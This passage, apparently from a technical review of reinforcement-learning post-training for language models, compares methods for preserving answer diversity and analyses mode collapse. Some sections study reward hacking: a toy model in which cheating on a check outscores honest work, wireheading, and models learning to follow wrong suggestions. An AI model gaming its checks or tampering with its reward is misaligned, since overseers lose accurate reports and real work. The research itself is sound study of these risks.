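The 7B model gained a lot, but the 32B model gained only slightly. Much of the 7B model's jump after the second stage came from one category, cryptographic puzzles, where its accuracy rose from 14.0 to 96.9 percent. The 32B model reached 95.8 percent on these puzzles with ordinary training alone. The two-stage models also had an extra round of training, so the order of the stages may not explain the whole gain.

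Pass@k training gives wrong responses some of the credit for a success, so the researchers tested whether crediting wrong responses helps by itself. They flipped the rewards of 10, 30 or 50 percent of wrong responses at random, and both accuracy and pass@k got worse. A larger k slowed learning because it shrinks the advantages, but a higher learning rate made up for this.

### Is pass@k a good training target?

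Verma recommends reading pass@1 and pass@k together to diagnose sharpening, which raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k. He advises developers to report whichever score matches their claim. He says that citing a pass@64 gain to defend a sharpened model is like reward hacking.

Pass@k is a useful diagnostic but can be a poor training target. For any one problem, pass@k rises only if pass@1 rises, so training for pass@k instead of pass@1 only changes how much weight each problem gets. Most users see only one response, and *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the new weighting can make that response worse. This happens when pass@k training gives more weight to problems whose updates lower success on others.

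Suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B 5 percent of the time. An update raises B's success rate to 6 percent but lowers A's to 40 percent. Average pass@8 rises from 66.6 to 68.7 percent, because eight attempts still nearly always solve A. Average accuracy on a single attempt falls from 27.5 to 23 percent.

Qu and colleagues used pass@k training on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. The larger k was, the fewer of these problems the model learned to solve. As with GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem when every response fails. When one response succeeds, the advantage gap between correct and wrong responses is smaller than in GRPO (1.14 instead of 3.02 with eight responses and k = 4), so the model learns less from a rare success.

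By contrast, *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that its version of pass@k training restarted learning on tasks where ordinary training had stalled. Both findings can be true if the model occasionally succeeded on those tasks. The paper also finds that lowering k during training improves both pass@1 and pass@k, which supports using pass@k as a temporary target.

### Learning mainly from failures

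In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems using only its wrong responses, each with a reward of −1. For comparison, they trained another copy using only correct responses.

A penalty lowers the logit of the sampled answer and raises the logit of every other answer in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer probability 0.60, a common correct answer 0.30, a rare correct answer 0.03 and another wrong answer 0.07. A step that lowers the first answer's logit by 0.24 changes these probabilities to 0.505, 0.384, 0.033 and 0.078. Both correct answers become more likely, so the penalty preserves the rare one. But the common one gains far more, and is now 11.8 times as likely as the rare one, up from ten times. The other wrong answer also gains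 probability until the model samples it and training penalises it.

Penalties also stop once the model no longer gets a problem wrong, so they don't keep narrowing the policy on that problem. They hardly affect tokens with a probability near 1, which protects ordinary grammar and notation in wrong responses.

The table shows pass@1 and pass@256 in percent. The last row shows a compromise that uses both kinds of response but gives rewards a tenth of the weight of penalties.

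| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2, 96.9 | 6.1, 46.7 | 41.0, 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3, 95.5 | 10.3, 50.0 | 61.7, 97.5 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1, 91.2 | 11.6, 43.3 | 62.6, 92.5 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7, 96.9 | 10.0, 53.3 | 60.9, 100.0 |
| Mostly penalties | 76.6, 96.7 | 10.6, 56.7 | 62.0, 97.5 |

Training with penalties alone gave nearly the same accuracy as GRPO and kept the untrained model's coverage. Training on correct responses alone lowered coverage on all three tests. On AIME 2025, the best model and the untrained model differ by three problems out of 30 at pass@256.

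The size of the contrast is surprising, because rewards of 1 and 0 differ from rewards of 0 and −1 only by a constant. With fresh samples for each update and no clipping, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average policy-gradient update. Sampling noise probably explains part of the difference. On a mastered problem, training on correct responses keeps reinforcing whichever ones appear, while training on wrong responses does nothing. Huang and colleagues found that this kind of noise lowered entropy when they rewarded every response equally. Zhu and colleagues also made several clipped updates per batch, and clipping affects rewards and penalties differently.

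Training with penalties alone led to a noticeable decline in performance after hundreds of updates. The compromise method didn't show this decline in the same study, but a method of this type did lose coverage in the 20-epoch runs on overtraining.

Another experiment suggests that penalties mostly bring out what a model can already do. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-4B solved 94.0 percent of the MATH test after training with penalties alone, almost the same as the 94.5 percent it solves with the mode on.

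### Bonuses for rarely seen answers

A penalty moves probability to whatever the model already finds likely. Song and colleagues instead reward answers for being new. They add a bonus to the advantage of each response:

b(x, a) = min{1, √(1/N(x, a))},

where N(x, a) is how often the model has given final answer a to question x during training. An answer seen once earns a bonus of 1, one seen four times earns 0.5, and one seen a hundred times earns 0.1. Counting whole solutions would be hopeless because almost every text is new, but the models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. The program doesn't apply the update to the final answer itself, only to the reasoning before it, so that the model can't collect the bonus by attaching random numbers to the same reasoning.

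With this bonus, the models solved more training questions but didn't consistently do better on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect the bonus leads the model back to answers the checking program has already rejected. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gains from the bonus until the model has given it four times, and loses after that. If every response in a group is correct, the method leaves out the bonus, since it would lower the reward for the right answer just because it is common.

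This historical bonus depends on everything the model has tried so far, so it doesn't guarantee variety within a group of responses. A model could maximise it by giving the same rarely tried answer eight times. Song and colleagues also tested a batch version, which penalises each response by the share of the group made up of other responses with the same answer. In a group of eight where one answer appears five times, another twice and a third once, the penalties are 0.5, 0.125 and 0. A model could avoid these penalties by giving the same eight different answers in every round, so the batch version doesn't guarantee that the model tries anything new.

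The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, with three runs per setting. Models trained using the historical bonus with a constant solved more training questions than those trained with GRPO, and had the best pass@k on new questions in most settings, for k up to 32. The batch version led to fewer solved training questions than the historical one, but better pass@k at large k by the end of training.

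In the Qwen runs, a group of eight responses to a question the model hadn't yet solved contained 4.81 different answers with GRPO, 4.86 with the historical bonus and 5.39 with the batch penalty. On solved questions, all three gave about 2.3, so the added variety is mainly different guesses on unsolved questions. Two correct solutions that reach the same number in different ways count as the same answer, so neither the bonus nor the penalty can protect a rare solution method.

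Song and colleagues also analyse a simplified model with K ways of reasoning and only m possible answers. They prove that counting answers doesn't speed up learning if the learner must try each way of reasoning separately. If learning about one way carries over to others with the same answer, the total reward lost over T attempts grows at most in proportion to √(m × T × log T), however large K is. Language models do generalise between similar solutions, but experiments are needed to show how far they meet this condition.

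### Training towards a distribution of good answers

Distribution matching sets a target probability for each answer, so training can push even a correct answer down if the policy produces it too often. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, use the target

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(β × r(y)),

where r(y) is the reward, scaled within each group of responses, and β is 15. For each response, training reduces the squared error

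(log Z + log π(y) − β × r(y) − log π_ref(y))².

Z is the number that makes the target probabilities sum to one, and a small extra network learns to estimate it. Log-probabilities become so large in magnitude for long responses that training becomes unstable, so the program divides them by response length, which changes the target somewhat.

Without that division, the target is the best policy under a KL penalty of strength 1/β. FlowRL can therefore preserve the reference model's proportions among correct answers, but its objective doesn't favor making them more even.

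FlowRL raised Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 48.4 percent, compared with 43.3 for PPO and 38.3 for GRPO. For the 7B model, the figures were 35.6, 32.0 and 32.5, respectively. GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of solutions to AIME problems, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the next best method.

However, the baselines were weak. GRPO raised the 7B model's accuracy on MATH500 only from 54.5 to 57.1 percent, whereas Yue and colleagues reached 74.4 percent with GRPO on the same base model. On AMC 2023, FlowRL's 7B model scored ten points lower than the GRPO model.

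Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL can still settle on one type of solution because it still minimises reverse KL, the "mode-seeking" direction. They also blame reverse KL for the collapse under GRPO. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument about the two directions of KL counts against this explanation. Li and colleagues also describe GRPO's target as the single response with the highest reward, but under a pass-or-fail check all correct responses share the highest reward.

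Their alternative, DMPO, sets a target only for the responses in the current group:

1. The training program gives each response a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is its reward and α controls how even the shares are.
2. It computes the policy's own shares from each response's average log-probability per token.
3. It adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to the usual GRPO loss.

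Unlike FlowRL, DMPO gives two equally good responses the same target, regardless of their probability under the reference model. But the pressure towards that target can be weak. If two 1,000-token solutions differ by 0.1 per token in log-probability, one is e^100 times less likely than the other, yet their shares differ by only about 10 percent. The target also has to be combined with GRPO, because with pass-or-fail rewards, α = 1 and two correct responses out of eight, the six wrong responses would still get 52 percent of the target.

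Li and colleagues tested DMPO on visual versions of ten hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. The quality ratio compares a solution with a conventional solver's, and an invalid solution scores zero. Both figures are percentages.

| Method | Valid solutions | Quality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7 | 38.4 |
| Clip-Cov | 56.4 | 38.3 |
| FlowRL | 58.6 | 38.9 |
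| Pass@k training (Chen and colleagues) | 62.7 | 34.8 |
| DMPO | 61.9 | 43.1 |

Pass@k training produced the most valid solutions, although Li and colleagues credit DMPO with producing the most. The solutions from Pass@k training were worse than GRPO's. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO averaged 44.5 percent, GRPO 42.5 and FlowRL 40.2, so FlowRL's advantage over GRPO didn't carry over to this comparison. The results support DMPO as a way to find better solutions. They provide less evidence about variety, since a quality ratio doesn't measure it and DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's.

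### Starting from part of a solution

All these methods depend on what the model samples. For problems that it never solves, Qu and colleagues use hints in a method called Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE):

1. They take a written solution to each hard problem, for example by a person.
2. They look for the shortest opening passage that lets the untrained model finish the problem at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
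3. They train on equal numbers of problems with and without the hint, using GRPO. The model learns only from its own continuations and never has to imitate the hint.

The model is meant to learn how to finish from a promising position, and then to reach such positions unaided. Reasoning models often revisit earlier steps, so a response with a hint also works through steps closer to the start of the problem. To test this explanation, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or paraphrase the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them, as they had predicted.

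They tested POPE by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the 256 hard problems from their interference experiment, adding easier problems in some runs. The table shows pass@1 and pass@16 in percent. The hard problems in the table are the training problems themselves, tested without hints, while HMMT 2025 is a separate mathematics competition.

| Training problems | Hard problems, no hints in training | Hard problems, POPE | HMMT 2025, no hints in training | HMMT 2025, POPE |
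|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6, 32.9 | 15.5, 42.5 | 31.0, 63.8 | 37.8, 67.5 |
| Hard and 256 easier | 8.2, 23.8 | 14.3, 38.9 | 37.2, 62.8 | 38.1, 67.2 |
| Hard and 1,000 easier | 2.2, 25.1 | 14.0, 36.4 | 37.0, 60.1 | 40.5, 70.4 |

Before training, the model scored 0.6 and 7.4 percent on the hard problems, so it could already solve a few of them. Training on the hard problems alone, without hints, raised pass@16 to 32.9 percent, which was most of the total gain. Adding hints raised it by about ten more points.

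Adding easier problems again lowered the best performance the model reached on the hard ones, but hints prevented most of that loss. In a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem delayed success on the hard one, while a closely related one helped slightly. Without hints, adding 1,000 easier problems still raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 49.6 to 61.9 percent.

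Other ways of using the same information did worse. Supervised training on the full written solutions left pass@16 on the hard problems at 12.4 percent and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.1 to 33.9 percent. Qu and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus and a higher clipping limit on the hard problems. Both made entropy grow out of control, and the model solved no more problems than with ordinary training.

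POPE needs a written solution for every hard problem and a model that follows instructions well. It may fail if the model lacks the knowledge to understand the hint. Some of the gain on the hard problems could come from the model memorizing them, so the improvement on HMMT is better evidence that it learned something general.

### What each kind of method can do

The table compares the methods by three things a developer might want.

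| Method | Slows the loss of variety | Restores variety among known answers | Reaches answers the model would not otherwise sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@k training | Yes, by dropping mastered problems | No | No |
| Mostly penalties | Yes, but less in long runs | No | Sometimes, if the answer is next in line |
| Bonuses for new answers | Yes | Only for different final answers | Sometimes, by speeding up the search |
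| FlowRL | Yes, by keeping the original proportions | No | No |
| DMPO | Probably | Weakly, among sampled responses | No |
| POPE | Not its purpose | No | Yes, with a written solution |

None of these methods is strong in the middle column. UCPO, the unlikeliness reward and MARA are better suited to it while the rarer answer still appears among the rollouts. Replay can help even after that answer stops appearing.

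The last column depends on how rare an answer is. A bonus or a penalty can help with an answer that turns up once in a few hundred attempts, because training will eventually sample it. If the probability is one in a billion, no reweighting of the rollouts will help, and the model needs outside information.

A developer can find out which case applies by sampling a few hundred responses to each problem before training. If some responses are correct but nearly all of those use one method, the developer needs a reward that favours other methods. If none are correct, giving the model a hint is a better use of computing time than increasing the bonus.

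## How the starting model settles what the reward leaves open

When the reward depends only on whether code passes its tests, tidy and sloppy solutions that pass earn the same reward, even though developers may care about the difference. The feedback loop between sampling and reinforcement then tends to amplify whichever style the starting model preferred or happened to produce early in training.

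### Toy models with three actions

Edward James Young of Geodesic, an AI safety non-profit in Cambridge, England, illustrated this in 2026 with a softmax policy over three actions. Two earn the same reward and the third earns less. With exact gradients, the higher-reward action that starts out more likely eventually dominates.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* leaves open whether the rarer of two equally good options disappears completely, but in the three-action model it does. Let v = e^(−z) for an action with logit z, so that π₁/π₂ = v₂/v₁, and let action 2 be the rarer of the two good actions. The paper shows that v₂ − v₁ stays constant and that v₃ grows without limit as the bad action, action 3, becomes less likely. Changes in the logits sum to zero, so the product v₁v₂v₃ is also constant, and v₁v₂ must shrink towards zero. Because v₂ exceeds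 v₁ by a fixed amount, only v₁ can approach zero, so π₁/π₂ grows without limit.

This takes a long time. Suppose the two good actions start with probabilities of 30 and 20 percent, and the bad one starts at 50 percent. When the bad action has fallen to 1 percent, the good ones are at 82 and 17 percent, so their ratio has risen from 1.5 to 4.8. The ratio reaches 13 when the bad action is down to 0.1 percent.

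Young also plotted twenty RLOO runs that learned from samples, starting with the two good actions equally likely. As in the simulations by Lochab and colleagues, chance early in training determined which action became more likely. The runs varied less with larger batches and a lower learning rate, but those runs also had more steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the three changes.

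### Traits and motives outside the reward

Young infers that training can strengthen a trait that has no effect on the reward. His example is a model that completes coding tasks equally well whether it feels happy or distressed. If it starts out mostly distressed, training could make it more so.

He applies the same reasoning to motives. In another toy model, two internal patterns complete the training tasks equally often, but only one of them also completes tasks in new situations. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two improve at exactly the same rate during training but behave differently on new tasks, so a developer who watched only training performance could not predict the difference.

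The starting model matters less when rewards differ. Suppose honest attempts solve 80 percent of tasks and cheating always passes the check. A policy starts with 10 percent honest attempts, 1 percent cheating and 89 percent failures, for an average reward of 0.09. The exact gradient raises the logit for honest attempts in proportion to 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.09) = 0.071, and the logit for cheating in proportion to 0.01 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.009. The policy therefore learns honest work first. Once failures are nearly gone, the average reward is about 0.80, roughly what honest attempts earn. Cheating still earns 1, so further training shifts the policy towards cheating.

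*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that a softmax policy learning from samples eventually settles on the best action with any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward. In these simple models, a good starting point can therefore delay cheating but not prevent it if cheating earns the most reward. When two actions are equally good, nothing in the reward corrects an early lead by one of them. Even a very low starting probability may not be enough protection, because in the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about how to get reward can start out rare and still dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough.

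### What experiments on language models show

Young stresses that his toy models don't prove anything about language models. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch, so they knew which solution formats were in each model's pretraining data. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems then pushed the models towards a single format, often within one pass through those problems.

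Neither a format's starting frequency nor its accuracy fully predicts whether a model will settle on it. One model with 150 million parameters started with 62 percent of its solutions in the format of a dataset called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28 percent in that of another, TinyGSM. It settled on TinyGSM, usually the more accurate format for models of this size. A second model had seen twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining but started with a similar mixture. It settled on OpenMathInstruct1, although its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start, and it ended with lower accuracy than the first model.

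These formats differ in accuracy, so they earn different average rewards. Single and double quotation marks come closer to earning equal rewards. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first used both around the descriptions in its code, then settled on one during training, though the reward depended only on the answer.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures* contains another near-tie. It fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to imitate three policies. Each answers questions labelled with years up to its cutoff (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuses later ones. The policies supplied 80, 15 and 5 percent of the examples, respectively. The paper then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025, which the 2025 and 2026 policies both answer. The 2025 policy was three times as common as the 2026 policy in the examples. After reinforcement learning, it produced 81 percent of responses,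 at least four times the 2026 policy's share. This fits the theory, though the ratio may have risen only slightly.

A further round of training on questions labelled 2026 raised the third policy's accuracy to 96 percent. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout, because none of the three policies answered them. The researchers built these policies on purpose, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

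*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives a formula for such side effects. If an update multiplies a response's probability by ω, and s measures how strongly the response shows a trait, the trait's average level changes by Cov(ω, s). For example, if 20 percent of responses show a trait and an update makes each of them 10 percent more likely, that share rises by two percentage points. The formula is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. For a fixed trait the formula is true by definition, so the experiments test only how well researchers can estimate the covariance from samples.

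In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The training reward favored following suggestions over guessing. With four options, following suggestions that are right half the time earns twice as much reward as guessing.

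A side effect can also spread to prompts where the reward doesn't apply. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that favored metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it.

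Young proposes a cleaner test of the starting model's influence. Researchers would fine-tune copies of a model so that each shows a harmless trait at a different rate, give all the copies the same reinforcement learning, and compare how often the trait appears afterwards.

### Can one kind of reward teach without limit?

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (Turner and Einhorn, 2023) attributes mode collapse to PPO's use of the value estimate (the predicted reward) as the baseline for its advantages. In the paper's example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The value estimate starts at zero and then equals the latest reward. Each advantage is added to the logit of the chosen word.

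Their alternative, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), compares the reward with a prediction for the particular word chosen. The table shows both methods step by step on the same four samples.

| Word sampled | Usual advantage | Probability of "wedding" | ACTDE advantage | Probability of "wedding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | +1.0 | 73% | +1.0 | 73% |
| party | −0.5 | 82% | +0.5 | 62% |
| party | 0 | 82% | 0 | 62% |
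| wedding | +0.5 | 88% | 0 | 62% |

With the usual advantage, the logit of "wedding" rises again each time the model samples it after having sampled "party", so its probability approaches 1. Under ACTDE, updates stop once the reward predictions are right. By then, each word's logit has risen by exactly its reward, so the final policy is proportional to π₀ × exp(r), where π₀ is the starting policy. Two equally rewarded answers keep their starting ratio, as they do under the best policy with a KL penalty, so ACTDE would preserve the starting model's preference between them without amplifying it.

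The result depends on how fast the predictions learn. If each prediction moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, the logit rises by ten times the reward in total, and the probability of "wedding" ends at 99.3 percent. Large differences in reward also leave little variety. Turner and Einhorn consider a policy that earns 10 for eating pizza and 100 for wireheading (tampering with its own reward). They put the final probability of pizza at 0.02 percent, but their formula gives less than one in 10^40.

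Einhorn tested ACTDE on a tiny transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The model earned 2 for defecting after cooperating, 0.5 for cooperating twice, −0.74 for defecting twice, and −1.76 for cooperating after defecting. The best strategy was to alternate, which PPO learned immediately. ACTDE also alternated at first, then drifted over 10,000 epochs towards a mixture of moves. Results varied across ten trials and depended on implementation details. Turner and Einhorn suspected that the policy was heading towards choosing moves at random, which they said would be disappointing. PPO's narrow policy was correct here, so the experiment doesn't show that ACTDE preserves anything useful.

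They also tried to compare the methods on language models playing text adventures, but the models couldn't learn the game. By the time the post appeared, Turner thought RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had previously believed.

Commenters on the post replied that the value estimate oscillates because the learning rate never shrinks, and that this oscillation doesn't cause collapse. They are right about the oscillation, which disappears when the baseline is the exact average. But even then, "wedding" scores above average as long as "party" has any probability, so the logit for "wedding" keeps rising, more and more slowly. Turner and Einhorn's broader claim that one kind of reward can drive unlimited updates therefore still holds.

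One commenter blamed exploration, because the policy updates only on what it has already tried. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, support this view. They describe on-policy sampling as a vicious cycle in which bad updates lead to worse samples, and prove that natural-gradient training finds the best action if it samples every action often enough. With natural gradients and a baseline of −1, which makes every action look better than expected, 5 to 22 percent of runs settled on an action with reward 0 instead of one with reward 1. With the usual baseline, the policy's expected reward, runs in a three-action test reached the best action. This counts against blaming the usual baseline, although they didn't study ties in reward.

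The same commenter argued that a policy should be nearly greedy once the best action is known, and shouldn't keep choosing a slap in the face over ice cream a fixed share of the time. Turner answered that rewards are a way to shape a network's decision-making, not a statement of what is best, so a model can learn to reason correctly without unlimited reinforcement. But stopping reinforcement early can leave a policy that still sometimes takes harmful actions. In another commenter's example, shelving a box earns 0.1, injuring a coworker earns −10, and both start out equally likely. ACTDE's final policy still injures someone about once in 24,000 choices. A nearly greedy policy is clearly better there, but when two answers have the same reward, being greedy doesn't determine which one to choose.

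### Unwanted behaviour that training never samples

Training can fail to penalise bad responses because they are rare, just as it can fail to reinforce rare good ones. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to a certain kind of prompt once in 100,000 times, and a training run samples 10,000 responses to such prompts. The chance that none is harmful is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or 90.5 percent, so about nine runs in ten would never penalise the behaviour directly. A run would need about 300,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one harmful response. At that rate, ten million similar prompts from users would later produce about 100 harmful responses.

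One penalty wouldn't help much either. A single harmful response in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65, which lowers its probability by at most about 5 percent in a tabular policy with a learning rate of 0.01.

An unsampled response can still become rarer when other responses gain probability. Suppose half of the model's usual responses to a prompt are good and half are bad, and training cuts the bad ones to 1 percent. In a tabular model with one common response of each kind, the probability of an unsampled harmful response would fall about fivefold, from one in 100,000 to one in 500,000. But if nearly all the model's responses are already acceptable, most groups of sampled responses provide no learning signal, and the harmful response stays about as likely as before.

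These figures are inferred from arithmetic and tables. Soubki and colleagues confirmed the limiting case in a simulated table, where a trait that no response showed could not become more or less common. None of the language-model experiments above followed a behaviour as rare as one in 100,000 through training. In a real network, penalising a more common bad habit might also suppress a rare one that resembles it. Shared parameters could also make the rare one more likely, much as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

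Developers can collect more examples to penalise by looking for prompts that make the behaviour more likely. If a prompt raises its probability to one in 100, 10,000 samples will contain about 100 examples. Whether penalising them also reduces the behaviour on ordinary prompts depends on how the model generalises, so developers would have to test ordinary prompts separately.
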